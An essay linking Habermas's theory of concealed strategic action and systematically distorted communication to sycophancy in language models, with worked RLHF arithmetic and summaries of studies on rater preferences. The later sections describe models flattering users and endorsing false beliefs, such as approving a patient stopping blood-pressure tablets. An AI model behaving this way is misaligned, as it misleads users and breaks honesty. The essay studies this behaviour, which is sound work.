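# Unconscious deception in Habermas's theory of communication and the steering of users by trained language models

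## What are communicative, strategic and concealed strategic action?

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) was a German philosopher and social theorist. He was a leading figure in the second generation of the Frankfurt School, the tradition of social criticism that Max Horkheimer and Theodor W. Adorno helped to found. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* dates his mature thought from *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), a two-volume work on how people act together by talking.

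Habermas's theory of communication centres on a distinction between talk that seeks agreement and talk that only tries to produce a result. A speaker who is after a result can appear to seek agreement, and Habermas held that she can even do this without noticing. This idea of unwitting deception appeals to people who think about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because the models' answers can steer people, meaning that they systematically affect what people believe, want or do, without anyone having planned it.

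### Seeking agreement and seeking a result

In communicative action, people pursue their own goals on the condition that they can fit their plans together on the basis of a shared view of the situation. Habermas gives this definition in a chapter reprinted, in a revised translation, in his *On the Pragmatics of Communication* (1998). For example, a doctor tells a patient with high blood pressure, "I recommend that you start on this drug." She wants to lower his blood pressure and perhaps to finish her clinic on time. He wants to avoid a stroke but would rather not take tablets for the rest of his life. These aims don't by themselves make the conversation strategic. If it turns out that he already takes something that reacts badly with the drug, the plan changes. His "yes" has to rest on reasons that he could examine and reject.

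Strategic action does not have to meet this condition. The speaker chooses a goal and the means that seem effective, and treats the hearer's decision as something to influence. (Habermas calls action instrumental when it does not depend on influencing another person's decision, as when a surgeon sets a bone.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* distinguishes strategic from communicative action by the hearer's motive. In strategic action, the speaker appeals to the hearer's desires and fears, and the hearer goes along to gain or avoid something, whether or not he finds the speaker's aim worthwhile.

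An onlooker may see no difference, since the patient swallows the same tablet either way. Habermas grants that force can produce what an observer would count as agreement. But the person who gave way cannot regard it as agreement if he can see that it came from outside pressure.

Habermas also denies that "communicative" and "strategic" are two descriptions of the same act. They name two attitudes, and under suitable conditions participants should be able to tell from their own intuitive knowledge which one they have taken. He adds that he wants to describe the general structure of reaching an understanding, not behavioural dispositions. Both points make his scheme awkward to apply to a language model, whose behavioural dispositions are much easier to observe than any attitude.

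### What a speaker vouches for

The doctor's sentence does more than pass on information. Habermas argues that anyone who speaks in order to reach an understanding raises three validity claims, that is, implicitly vouches for three things: that what she says or presupposes is true, that it is right for her to say it in this setting, and that she sincerely means it. The easiest way to see the three is to watch someone say no. Habermas's own example is a professor who asks a seminar student for a glass of water. The student can answer that he is not her employee, or that she only wants to make him look bad in front of the others, or that the nearest tap is too far away. The blood-pressure patient has the same choices:

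- "That drug doesn't work for people with my condition." He disputes the truth of what the recommendation presupposes.
- "I asked you for the options. It isn't your place to choose for me." He disputes its rightness.
- "You only say that because the manufacturer pays you." He disputes her sincerity.

Each refusal calls for a different kind of reply. If the patient disputes the truth of what the doctor says, she can show him the trial results. If he disputes its rightness, she can appeal to what patients are entitled to expect of a doctor, and if he questions that norm too, she can argue for it. Habermas calls this step from ordinary talk into open argument about a disputed claim "discourse". The doctor can't prove her sincerity by argument, however, because a liar could offer the same argument. In Habermas's view, a speaker can make her sincerity credible only by behaving consistently with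 her words, so the patient has to look at what the doctor does, for instance whether she changes the prescription when it stops helping.

(In an essay of 1976 Habermas counted a fourth claim, that the utterance is comprehensible. The 1981 book treats comprehensibility as a precondition of the other three. He later also allowed for weaker forms of communicative action, in which not all three claims are at stake.)

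Most patients ask for none of this before they take the tablets, and Habermas does not think them foolish. In his account, a hearer accepts what a speaker says because she gives a warranty that she will supply convincing reasons if he asks, so the patient need not have checked anything. Legewie, in a lecture also titled *The Theory of Communicative Action*, describes the validity claims as a mutual "leap of faith" in the other person's trustworthiness. Ordinary life would stall without this trust, and a dishonest speaker can exploit it.

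### Strategic action in the open

Suppose now that the doctor says, "Take the drug, or find yourself another doctor." She is attaching a penalty to refusal instead of offering a reason to think the drug a good idea. Habermas says that such a speaker raises a claim to power instead of a claim to validity, meaning that her demand depends on the penalties or rewards she controls. The patient can yield or refuse, but she has put forward nothing that he could criticise as false or unjustified. She has hidden nothing, though, since he knows what she wants and how she means to get it. This is open strategic action, and it includes much of ordinary bargaining.

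Giving an order is not necessarily strategic action. Habermas compares a bare demand to stop smoking with a flight attendant's direction to stop smoking before landing. The attendant appeals to safety regulations, and a passenger who objects can ask whether those regulations are lawful or justified and is entitled to an answer. The direction is therefore communicative, however firmly the attendant gives it.

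A conversation can shift from communicative to strategic action partway through. Gross (2010), in *Systematically Distorted Communication*, retells an encounter that the physician John Abramson described. A man with tennis elbow listened to Abramson's advice, then asked for Celebrex, a heavily advertised anti-inflammatory. Abramson explained that it would relieve the pain no better than similar drugs and cost much more. The man replied that his insurance would pay, and made it plain that he would find another doctor to prescribe it if Abramson refused. Until then the two had been exchanging reasons, but the threat to leave was a sanction.

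### Strategic action in disguise

Suppose the doctor who says "I recommend that you start on this drug" does so because the manufacturer pays her for every prescription. Her words and the claims she appears to raise are the same as before, and the patient trusts her as usual. But she is trying to get the patient to start on the drug, and would keep trying even if the reasons were against it.

To explain how this is possible, Habermas borrows a distinction from the British philosopher J. L. Austin, who separated what a speaker does *in* saying something (recommending, warning, promising) from what she brings about *by* saying it (frightening someone, misleading him, getting him to buy). Austin called the first kind of act illocutionary and the second perlocutionary. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, Habermas adds that a speaker can achieve an illocutionary aim only by making it plain,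 but must not admit to a perlocutionary aim if she wants to succeed. His examples are an officer who orders an attack to send his own troops into a trap, and someone who tells a long story late in the evening to keep a guest from leaving. The paid doctor also has an aim she must not admit to. If she added "and I get a fee for each packet", her recommendation would lose most of its force.

This looks too strong as a rule about every effect that people produce by talking, since a doctor can say "I'm telling you this to put your mind at rest" and succeed. The category of concealed strategic action requires only the narrower point that at least one person acts for a result while the others wrongly believe that the normal conditions for reaching an understanding hold. A doctor who conceals an aim behind a recommendation still needs the patient to understand it as a recommendation, or the patient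 would not act on it. Habermas therefore regards the result-seeking use of language as parasitic on the use that seeks understanding.

Hinting can look like concealed strategic action but falls outside the category. People often hint at what they cannot yet say directly, especially early in a conversation, when they do not share a view of the situation. A doctor may approach a frightening diagnosis through indirect remarks, so that the patient begins to guess it. Habermas accepts such strategic elements within communicative action, provided that the conversation as a whole meets the conditions for reaching an understanding.

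The other case is the side effect. Suppose the honest doctor mentions the risk of a stroke, and the patient is so frightened that he agrees to everything. She neither intended nor foresaw this. Habermas calls such unforeseen effects perlocutionary only in a trivial sense, and says that unintended consequences can occur in communicative action at any time. But if the patient might think she frightened him on purpose, the doctor has to explain herself and, if necessary, apologise. Otherwise he will feel deceived and start acting strategically too. So the size of an effect on the hearer never determines whether an act was strategic. Treating a side effect as innocent also depends on the speaker being able to notice it and answer for it.

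### The tree

Habermas arranges the distinctions as a tree, on page 333 of the first volume of *The Theory of Communicative Action*. Legewie reproduces it with slight changes, and its branches run as follows:

```
Social action
├── Communicative action
└── Strategic action
    ├── Open strategic action
    └── Concealed strategic action
        ├── Conscious deception
        │   (manipulation)
        └── Unconscious deception
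            (systematically distorted communication)
```

The two lowest branches predate the book. In a note added to the 1979 English translation of his essay "What Is Universal Pragmatics?", Habermas already sets manipulative action beside systematically distorted communication and says that the manipulator deliberately behaves "in a pseudoconsensual manner". In the book, on the page before the tree, he writes of "latent" strategic action, meaning manipulation, and contrasts it with the unconscious variety. The tree puts both varieties on the concealed branch. "Latent" and "concealed" can therefore be used interchangeably, as long as neither is taken to indicate whether the speaker knows what she is doing.

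Legewie warns that these are ideal types and that everyday conversation usually mixes them. The doctor may both believe in the drug and enjoy the fee. To place her on the tree, we would have to know what her recommendation actually depends on. She may be the only person who could tell us, and even she may not know.

The sharpest definition of manipulation is on page 264 of Habermas's *A Reply to My Critics* (1982), which Gross quotes. In manipulation, at least one participant deceives the others about the fact that she is not fulfilling the conditions of communicative action, which she has apparently accepted. The definition does not require harm or false statements. The drug may be a good one, and everything the paid doctor says about it may be true. She manipulates the patient because she knowingly leads him to treat as advice something she would have said whether or not it was good advice.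 A doctor who takes the fee but would have given the same recommendation without it, for the same reasons, has a conflict of interest but is not manipulating anyone under this definition.

In systematically distorted communication, at least one party deceives themselves about the fact that they are acting to get a result. An example is a doctor whose judgement a company's promotion has subtly biased.

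### A speaker that nobody briefed

The patient might instead ask a language model and get the doctor's sentence back, word for word. A language model is a mathematical function that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Its developers first run it over a very large body of writing and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives higher probability to the words that actually come next. The resulting model continues text fluently but may not behave like a helpful assistant. The developers then train it on sample conversations and on preferences. For preference training, human raters or other AI systems compare several answers to the same question and mark the better ones. The developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those verdicts, and an automatic procedure adjusts the language model until its answers get higher predicted scores. Many developers also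 train on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Because of the texts or the raters' tastes, the model can end up telling patients more about one drug than another without anyone having decided that it should. The model has no fee to hide, and it is unclear whether it has anything that Habermas would call an attitude. Its sentence still reads as advice, and the patient trusts it as he would trust a doctor. If a model steers its users and nobody meant it to, where in the tree does that steering belong?

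## How can speakers distort communication without knowing it?

Steering that nobody planned fits most obviously on the tree's branch for unconscious deception, which Habermas calls systematically distorted communication. He worked on the idea from the late 1960s to the early 1980s. He began with the neurotic patient in psychoanalysis, extended the idea to families and whole societies, and gave it a place in his theory of action. His versions of the idea differ on what the speaker has to be doing, and even on whether she has to be fooled.

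### A motive without words

Habermas came to the idea through a dispute with Hans-Georg Gadamer, the best-known theorist of hermeneutics (the theory of interpretation). Gadamer held that people understand one another from within a tradition and a shared language. Habermas objected that people also use a shared language to hide things, sometimes from themselves, and that an interpreter who simply trusts it will miss this. Micaloni's *Bisogni repressi e deformazione del testo pubblico* ("Repressed Needs and the Deformation of the Public Text") explains Habermas's turn to Freud largely by this objection. Whitebook's *Marriage of Marx and Freud* (2004) traces the Freud chapters of Habermas's *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968) partly to his discussions with the psychoanalysts Alexander Mitscherlich and Alfred Lorenzer of the Sigmund Freud Institute.

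Suppose that a small boy is often furious with his father, who punishes any show of anger. Habermas's account of what can follow has five steps:

1. The child is in conflict with someone stronger. He can't win and he can't leave, so he flees inwardly.
2. He removes from the language he shares with others the words that would express his motive. "I'm angry with you" stops being something he can say.
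3. He loses access to the motive himself. People grasp their own wishes largely in the words they would use to tell others about them, so what he cannot say to anyone he eventually cannot say to himself. He treats this part of his mind as something foreign, an "it" (Freud's *Es*, the id).
4. The motive goes on working, but more like a cause than a reason. He could weigh, defend or give up a motive that he was able to state. He can take no position on this one.
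5. The motive comes back as a symptom, which stands in for the words he has lost. As a grown man he says, and believes, that he respects his manager. He also misses her deadlines and nobody else's.

The man's grammar is intact. Gross quotes the passage in which Habermas says that the structure of public language stays intact while part of its meaning becomes private. The man has given his manager a significance that belongs to his father. The link follows a rule, but the rule comes from the accidents of his own life and nobody else shares it. As a result, neither he nor his colleagues can understand the missed deadlines.

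Habermas means "cause" in step 4 only by analogy. Gravity acts the same whether or not anyone understands it, but a split-off motive can lose its influence once the person manages to put it into words again. Micaloni points out that Habermas never explains how a repressed symbol acts on behaviour. This is a gap because the theory depends on motives that act without the speaker's knowledge.

Habermas recognises the disturbance by three signs. First, the speaker uses words in ways that depart from the public rules, as when a slip or a strange omission interrupts an ordinary sentence. Second, he rigidly repeats the same scene whatever the circumstances. Third, his words, actions and gestures no longer match. The man with the deadlines shows the last two signs, and he would show the first if he called his manager by his father's name. Any one of these signs can have an ordinary explanation, such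 as a badly kept diary, so the case for distortion rests on the pattern they form.

The signs also require an unusual kind of reading. A scholar who finds a gap in an old manuscript assumes that damp or a careless copyist caused it and tries to restore the missing words, whereas Freud assumed that the author made the gap and that it both hides something and expresses it. Habermas (1970), in *On systematically distorted communication*, concludes that the analyst can understand a distorted utterance only by explaining it, which requires theoretical assumptions as well as skill in listening. He calls this depth hermeneutics.

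In this first version, a speaker who understood his symptom would no longer have it. But Habermas says much more about what the patient cannot express than about what the patient does to the people he talks to.

### Keeping the peace

"Reflections on Communicative Pathology" (1974) locates the distortion in the interaction between people. According to the summary by its translator, Barbara Fultner, in her introduction to Habermas (2001), *On the Pragmatics of Social Interaction*, people in distorted communication keep violating validity claims, and nobody objects or asks for reasons. They have a conflict that they can't quite suppress but dare not bring into the open, for instance because it threatens their idea of who they are.

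Suppose a daughter says at dinner that she doesn't want to take over the family shop. Her mother says she looks tired. Her father says, "Good, so we're agreed that it can wait until the summer," and no one objects. The father has asserted an agreement that the family never reached. Habermas calls the result a pseudo-consensus, an apparent agreement that holds only because something goes unsaid. The tactics he describes include recasting a disagreement as an agreement, breaking off the conversation, and responding to someone's gesture with a false one. In the extreme case, a person behaves so inconsistently that others can no longer make sense of him.

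The family depends on the claims it violates, because "We're agreed" keeps the peace only if everyone treats it as a sincere statement of fact. Fultner therefore places such utterances between a successful speech act and what Austin called a misfire, in which the act does not take place, as when someone with no authority to marry people conducts a wedding. The father's speech act does succeed, as far as anyone at the table can tell.

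Habermas looks at families because they have to act as a unit while also satisfying each member's wants. People also expect relatives to talk things through more than they expect it of business partners, whereas a buyer and a seller can walk away from each other without embarrassment. Families with more potential for conflict solve their problems less well, and that potential depends on how power is distributed within the family. Habermas allows, though, that an unequal distribution can be healthy.

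Gross takes from the same essay the psychiatrist R. D. Laing's remark that the more a person's sense of identity is fantasy, the more intensely he defends it. Gross also describes two ways such families go wrong. In one, a member is upset and another stays calm. The first takes the calm for indifference and gets angry, which makes the second angry too. In the other, everyone adjusts to everyone else, and hostility grows while the family appears peaceful.

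If this family has always talked like this, it may be unclear in what sense its talk is distorted. Habermas compares it with an idealised discussion, the "ideal speech situation", in which all participants may assert, question and object on equal terms and only the better argument counts. He accepts that real discussions usually fall short of this standard. Because the standard doesn't depend on cultural customs or a statistical average, he can call a way of talking distorted even where everyone talks that way, as he needs to do when he turns to societies.

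According to Fultner, speakers are unaware of their violations only in the strongest cases. Her examples are a competent speaker who is unintelligible without realising it, a spouse who is self-deceived about their feelings, and someone who breaks a norm while thinking she is following it. So there must be weaker cases, in which the father knows that nobody has agreed. Fultner also says that the distortion is not a retreat from communicative to strategic action. Such a retreat would end communicative action, which here continues despite the violations.

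### Mistaken about one's own attitude

Habermas's 1981 tree diagram places systematically distorted communication under strategic action, so by then he had changed his mind or his emphasis. The note he added to "What Is Universal Pragmatics?" in 1979 shows an intermediate stage. He writes there that in such communication, at least one participant has persuaded himself that an agreement is in place when it isn't.

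*The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) and Habermas's 1982 reply to critics describe a person who mistakes her own strategic action for communicative action. The father at the dinner table fits the 1979 note if he has persuaded himself that the family agrees. To fit the 1981 definition, he must also be trying to get the shop inherited, whatever his daughter's reasons against it, while believing that he is only talking things over with her.

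Habermas attributes such pathologies to a confusion between the two attitudes, which he compares with child development. A small child confuses his own feelings with facts about the world and with what other people expect. He gradually learns to keep these apart, and can then mix them on purpose in jokes, stories and irony. An ironic speaker controls the confusion, and a hearer who knows the convention can see through it. In systematically distorted communication, the speaker has no such control. Still drawing on Freud, Habermas says that unconscious ways of dealing with conflict disturb communication within a person and between people at the same time.

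Habermas's definition of unconscious deception is in tension with his claim that participants should be able to tell which attitude they have taken. He restricts that claim to suitable conditions, and one could read unconscious distortion as what happens when those conditions fail. But then the speaker's own report can't settle which attitude she has taken, and other evidence is needed. If a doctor examines her attitude and finds only goodwill, the best evidence against her is what she does when the reasons change. If she keeps recommending a drug after the reasons for it no longer hold, her recommendation never depended on them.

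### Convictions that nobody had to defend

Habermas already extended his account from the individual to society in his 1968 book. Therborn, in *Jurgen Habermas*, observes that Habermas conceives of domination as distorted communication and takes the idea from Freud. Micaloni explains that people repress needs their society gives them no acceptable way to satisfy, so the censor a child internalizes enforces rules that come partly from social institutions. Habermas went further and wrote that the "configurations" that drive individuals to neurosis also move societies to set up institutions. Gross finds this too sweeping and thinks an institution resembles a neurosis only insofar as it responds rigidly, like an economy that keeps producing goods whether or not consumers want or can afford them.

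Habermas gives a more exact account in an essay, quoted by Gross, on the political theorist Hannah Arendt's concept of power. He describes "structural violence", which, unlike a beating or a threat, nobody experiences as violence. It blocks, without anyone noticing, the conversations in which people would form the convictions that make a political order legitimate to them. People still form convictions, but through these they deceive themselves about themselves and their situation. Habermas calls such illusions ideologies when they acquire the power of common convictions. Thompson, in *Universal pragmatics*, describes ideology more briefly as communication that the exercise of power has systematically distorted.

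Suppose the staff of a firm think it bad manners to mention their salaries, and the firm pays women less than men for the same work. Everyone there, women included, says that the firm pays fairly. They are sincere and would gladly discuss pay if it came up, but the custom keeps it from coming up. Their agreement then makes the custom look harmless, since nobody sees a need to compare salaries in a firm they believe is fair. The result is a pseudo-consensus that doesn't require anyone to pursue a hidden aim.

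Gross argues that structural violence creates ideologies, which in turn create systematically distorted communication. He also borrows the notion of hegemony from the critic Raymond Williams. Hegemony is the whole body of practices and expectations that makes a set of convictions feel like plain reality, and Gross uses it to explain why arguing against those convictions so seldom changes much.

### Four conditions

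The versions differ as follows.

| Version | What the self-deception is about | Must the speaker be self-deceived? | Must the speaker be after a result? | What keeps the distortion going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single mind (1968, 1970) | The speaker's own motive | Yes | Habermas does not make this a requirement | A childhood conflict |
| Family (1974) | Feelings, norms or the speaker's own intelligibility | Only in the strongest cases | No, communicative action continues | A conflict that the family can't face |
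| Note of 1979 | Whether the agreement still holds | At least one party must be | Habermas does not make this a requirement | Habermas names no cause |
| Action theory (1981, 1982) | The speaker's own attitude | At least one party must be | Yes | An unconscious way of dealing with conflict |
| Society (essay on Arendt) | Oneself and one's situation | Yes | No | Unnoticed barriers to communication |

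The most serious disagreement is about speakers who know they are deceiving. In the family version, a father who cynically announces an agreement takes part in systematically distorted communication, just as a father who believes in it does. Under the action theory, the cynical father is a manipulator. The action theory is the better guide here because only self-deception separates the two lowest branches of the tree, manipulation and systematically distorted communication. The society version widens the category in a different way, by dropping the requirement that the speaker be after a result. It therefore includes every sincere conviction that power has sheltered from criticism. That may be the right definition of ideology, but it is too broad to define one particular way of acting on a hearer.

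Taking the action theory as the core, and adding what the other versions say about causes, gives four conditions:

1. The speaker acts for a result (success orientation). She would go on trying to get the hearer to believe or do the thing even if the reasons were against it. A doctor who recommends a poor drug because she has misread a trial, and who changes her mind when someone corrects her, fails this condition. She has made an honest mistake.
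2. The talk looks like an attempt to reach understanding. The speaker seems to offer advice or information that the hearer could question. Open threats and open bargaining fail this condition.
3. The speaker deceives herself about the first two points: she takes her strategic talk for what it appears to be. The manipulator fails this condition.
4. Something lasting produces the distortion. It may be an old conflict, a distribution of power or an institution, and it will produce the same distortion again tomorrow. A doctor who pushes a prescription one afternoon to finish on time, without noticing that she is doing so, meets the first three conditions but has only had a lapse.

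Ignorance alone does not meet the third condition. Gross contrasts distorted communication with a field's technical vocabulary. Surgeons in training learn complicated terms without thinking about the reasons for them, and power is involved because they must learn the terms to enter the profession. But nobody is self-deceived, because the terms have a rationale that a trainee can learn by asking.

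### Three cases

Gross applies the category to three cases he chose: doctors and drug promotion, the language of Nazi Germany, and sexist language. He says so few cases can refine a theory but cannot test it decisively.

Doctors are the best-fitting example. Drug companies try to influence what doctors prescribe, and some doctors are influenced while sincerely denying it. Gross writes that for this to happen, they must be "both convinced and convinced that they are not convinced". He cites a survey of doctors in training by Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee, in which 84% thought that gifts from the industry affected other doctors, while most thought that they themselves were unaffected. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because both beliefs could be true if some doctors are susceptible and others aren't, and a survey of opinions can't show who is mistaken.

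A study by Orlowski and Wateska, which Gross also cites, comes closer because it looked at prescriptions. A drug company paid all expenses for doctors to attend symposia in the American sun belt, and afterwards they prescribed more of its drugs. Most of them did not believe that such enticements changed their prescribing. But they may have heard good arguments at the symposia, in which case nothing distorted their judgement. Gross's best answer is a review of the research literature, which found that doctors who rely more on promotion prescribe less appropriately. This is still a correlation, and careless prescribers may simply be more willing to listen to sales representatives.

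Gross explains how someone can act for a result without knowing it by drawing on Dana and Loewenstein's review of research on self-serving bias. People with a stake in a decision fail to stay objective even when they try, and they deny the bias and give in to it even after someone has explained it to them. Their interest works indirectly, by changing which information they look for and how they weigh it. So a doctor who has enjoyed a drug company's hospitality may honestly consult her reasons when she sees a patient, and find that they favour the company's drug. She feels she is following the evidence, but her stake had already influenced which articles she read and which doubts she pursued.

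On this account she meets all four conditions. Her recommendation serves an interest of her own, she appears to be advising, she believes that she is advising, and the cause is a permanent feature of the medical system. Gross lists several such features in the United States: appointments too short for a doctor to argue with a patient, insurance that hides the price of drugs, and industry funding of research. In one survey he reports, 71% of the patients who asked for a drug they had seen advertised received a prescription for it.

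The result a self-deceived speaker pursues may not be her own. Gross says that such speakers have "ceded control" of the exchange, in a family to other family members, alive or internalised, and in politics to governments or special interests. A doctor with no stake of her own who had absorbed the company's claims and repeated them in good faith would be passing on the company's strategy. Habermas's definition concerns the speaker's own attitude, so it does not obviously cover her. The company would meet the first condition, and the doctor would meet the third.

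The same problem is worse in Gross's second case. Victor Klemperer was a scholar of Jewish descent who survived the Nazi period in Dresden and recorded how the regime changed the German language. After the Allies bombed the city, he fled and befriended a Lithuanian pharmacist. She opposed the war and disliked Hitler's contempt for other nations, since her own grandmother was Lithuanian. Klemperer suggested that the same argument applied to the Jews. She said that was a somewhat different case, although she had always avoided Jews and knew none. After an air raid frightened them both, she burst out that it was "a Jewish war after all".

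The pharmacist believed she was saying something plainly true, and Gross counts her as self-deceived. The regime had made sure the sentence was available to her. According to Klemperer, Joseph Goebbels and Alfred Rosenberg invented few new words. They changed the value and frequency of existing ones, so that people who kept hearing "fanatical" in place of "heroic" came to think of fanaticism as a virtue. Even Jews used this vocabulary. The pharmacist's remark fits the society version of the category very well. It fits the action theory badly, since it is hard to say what result she was trying to get from Klemperer, and the people in Berlin who did want a result knew what they were doing.

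Sexist language, the third case, is distorted communication that nobody set up. Gross imagines an airline passenger who says, "How about some more coffee, hon?" The request is affectionate when he makes it to his wife, and he may think it equally friendly when he makes it to a middle-aged flight attendant, but she has good reason to find it demeaning. Gross also points to patterns built into grammar and vocabulary, such as the French rule that a man and a woman together take a masculine ending. He thinks it unlikely that anyone designed these patterns to keep men in charge. He guesses that they go back to a division of labour among hunter-gatherers, and that later speakers kept using them, mostly without noticing, in societies where men's power no longer had that basis. The evidence for this origin is thin, but his argument requires only that speakers can inherit a distortion that nobody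 designed.

The contrast with the Nazi case shows that whether somebody planned a distortion is a separate question from whether the speaker knows what she is doing. Goebbels planned his distortion, but the pharmacist was as unaware as the man on the plane. Drug promotion falls in between, because the companies plan to change what doctors prescribe, but Gross regards the harm to patients as incidental to competition for sales.

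Unconscious distortion can also become manipulation while the words stay the same. Once people have pointed out what sexist expressions do, a speaker who continues to use them to keep women in their place is knowingly acting strategically, which is manipulation. Gross also counts opponents of feminist language reform as manipulators, "despite their disclaimers". By his own definition this goes too far, because some of them may have heard the criticism and sincerely rejected it, and he treats sincere denial as the mark of self-deception in the doctors.

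## How do trained models steer users without anyone planning it?

Gross's airline passenger picked up "hon" from other speakers, and nobody designed the distortion. A language model can similarly pick up a bias from the writing and judgments its developers train it on. This trained-in bias is a stable tendency in the model's answers that comes from its data or training signal and that nobody set as a goal. Because training is a mathematical process, we can calculate how a slight preference among raters grows into a habit in the model.

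### Where a bias can come from

Suppose a patient with high blood pressure writes to a model: "I've stopped my tablets because I feel fine. That's sensible, isn't it?" The model replies that he knows his own body best. This is bad advice because high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so how he feels is a poor guide to his risk. The reply could have had any of three causes.

One source of unplanned steering is the text that the model learned from. People who stop taking their tablets and feel better may write about it online more often than people who stop and have a stroke, and a model trained to predict such writing will give the good outcome a higher probability. Nobody chose that opinion, although the developers chose the texts. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in predictive text, mentions a cultural case in which Indian participants who wrote with AI suggestions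 described Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) examines this effect. A likely cause is that much of the English text about these festivals is written for outsiders.

Another is the raters' preferences, which may slightly favor reassuring answers over unwelcome ones. Each rater judges some of the pairs of answers without deciding how the model should treat patients who stop their tablets.

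The last is the target the developers choose, such as supportive answers or answers that users mark with a thumbs-up. Choosing it is a decision about how the model should behave, and one can ask the developers to justify it.

### From 60 in 100 to 98 in 100

The raters' contribution is the easiest to calculate. Suppose they see the reassuring answer beside one that tells the patient to go back to his tablets, and 60 in 100 prefer the reassuring one. The developers fit a reward model to such verdicts. A common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a score, the reward, in such a way that the gap between two rewards predicts how often raters will prefer one answer to the other:

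```
share who prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))
gap = reward of A − reward of B
```

A share of 60 in 100 requires a gap of ln(60/40), which is about 0.41.

When the developers then train the language model to earn higher rewards, they don't want it to drift too far from the original model, which writes fluent and varied text, so they subtract a penalty for leaving it:

```
maximise: average reward − w × distance from the original model
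```

Here w is the penalty weight. The distance is a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the new model answers exactly as the old one did, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the old one seldom gave. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, base their analysis on the exact solution to this problem. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for preference training with human raters.) The solution is:

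```
new probability of an answer = original probability × e^(reward / w) / Z
```

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when one compares two answers, which leaves a simple rule for the odds:

```
new odds = original odds × e^(gap / w)
```

Suppose the original model gave the two answers equally often and the penalty weight is 0.1. The rule multiplies the original odds of 1 to 1 by e^(0.405/0.1), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The new model gives the reassuring answer about 98 times in 100 and the correction about twice.

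It may seem odd that a 60–40 preference should produce this. But nothing in the objective asks the model to reproduce the raters' proportions. Moving from an even split to 98 in 100 raises the average reward by about 0.20 and costs only about 0.06 in penalty, so the optimiser moves. The result matches the raters' proportions only when the penalty weight is 1:

| Penalty weight | Odds multiplied by | Reassuring answers per 100 |
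|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69 |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88 |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98 |

At the lowest penalty weight, the model almost never gives the correction that 40 in 100 raters preferred. This can happen without anyone wanting a model that flatters users. The raters judged the answers honestly, and the developers chose the penalty weight to improve the answers' general quality.

By the same arithmetic, training can also reduce flattery. If 60 raters in 100 preferred the correction, training would cut the reassuring answer to 2 in 100. The result also depends on how often the original model gave the reassuring answer. If it did so only once in 100 times, the same training toward reassurance would raise the rate to 37 in 100. If it did so once in 10,000 times, the new rate would still be below 1 in 100. Training therefore has little flattery to amplify in a model that already gives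 the correct answer almost every time, whatever the user believes.

### What the calculation idealises

The formula assumes that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons and represents them perfectly. It also assumes that the optimiser can set the probabilities separately for every question and continues until it reaches the best solution. Real developers have a limited number of comparisons, adjust one network that has to serve all questions, and stop when they run out of time or money. The figure of 98 is therefore the optimum under these assumptions, and an actual model may end up well short of it. The model may also go wrong in other ways, because an optimiser exploits the reward model's mistakes.

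A real model also chooses among countless answers. Some reassuring answers will get higher rewards than others, and under strong optimisation the highest-scoring ones matter more than the average. Shapira and colleagues show that optimisation can favour a few agreeable answers with very high rewards even when corrections score higher on average.

To test whether real reward models contain such gaps, they added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for instance a wrong answer that the user suggests while admitting doubt. For each question, they obtained 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeable answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions, while the corrections scored higher for the majority.

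The researchers then used a simple form of optimisation, drawing several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. As they drew more answers, the model endorsed false beliefs more often on the questions where the rewards favoured agreement and less often on the others, which is the direction the calculation predicts. The experiment doesn't test the size of the effect in a commercial model, and answers that a model writes when instructed to agree may differ from those it would write anyway.

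### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that raters encourage it. They described the pairs of answers in a set of preference data from the AI company Anthropic by 23 features, and estimated how well each feature predicted the raters' choice. Other things being equal, raters favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, though they also favoured truthful answers.

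Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might favour agreement because he finds the agreeable answer kinder, or because he shares the user's mistake and so picks the answer he thinks is true. They expect the bias to be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), the newest study of the raters, complicates the story. Agreeing with a user who is right is no fault, so the researchers used an automated grader that judges first whether the user's claim deserves agreement and then how far the answer agrees with it. The grader matched human experts on about 92% of test cases. The researchers applied it to three sets of preference data, including the one Sharma and colleagues had studied. In that set, the preferred answer was the more agreeable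 one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, almost exactly as in the worked example. In Community Alignment, a data set that samples people in five countries to study diverse values, the figure was about 52%.

Much of this preference was appropriate because the user was right. But when users made mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, still preferred the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, raters preferred the less agreeable answer by 2 points. Who does the rating and what developers ask of them seem to matter a good deal.

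This weakens the idea that people in general reward flattery. But preference training could produce a model that flatters users even when raters judge well. If most users in the data are right, raters will properly prefer agreement, and the model may learn that agreement earns reward and so agree with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it, since they did not train a model on the data.

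Raters can also reward only what they can judge. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that preference training had made a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who checked them. Confident prose does not affect the result when a test runs a program or a checker verifies a proof, and developers now do much of their training on tasks like these. No such test exists for the patient's question about his tablets, so answers like the one he gets still depend on what somebody prefers.

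### A decision with a by-product

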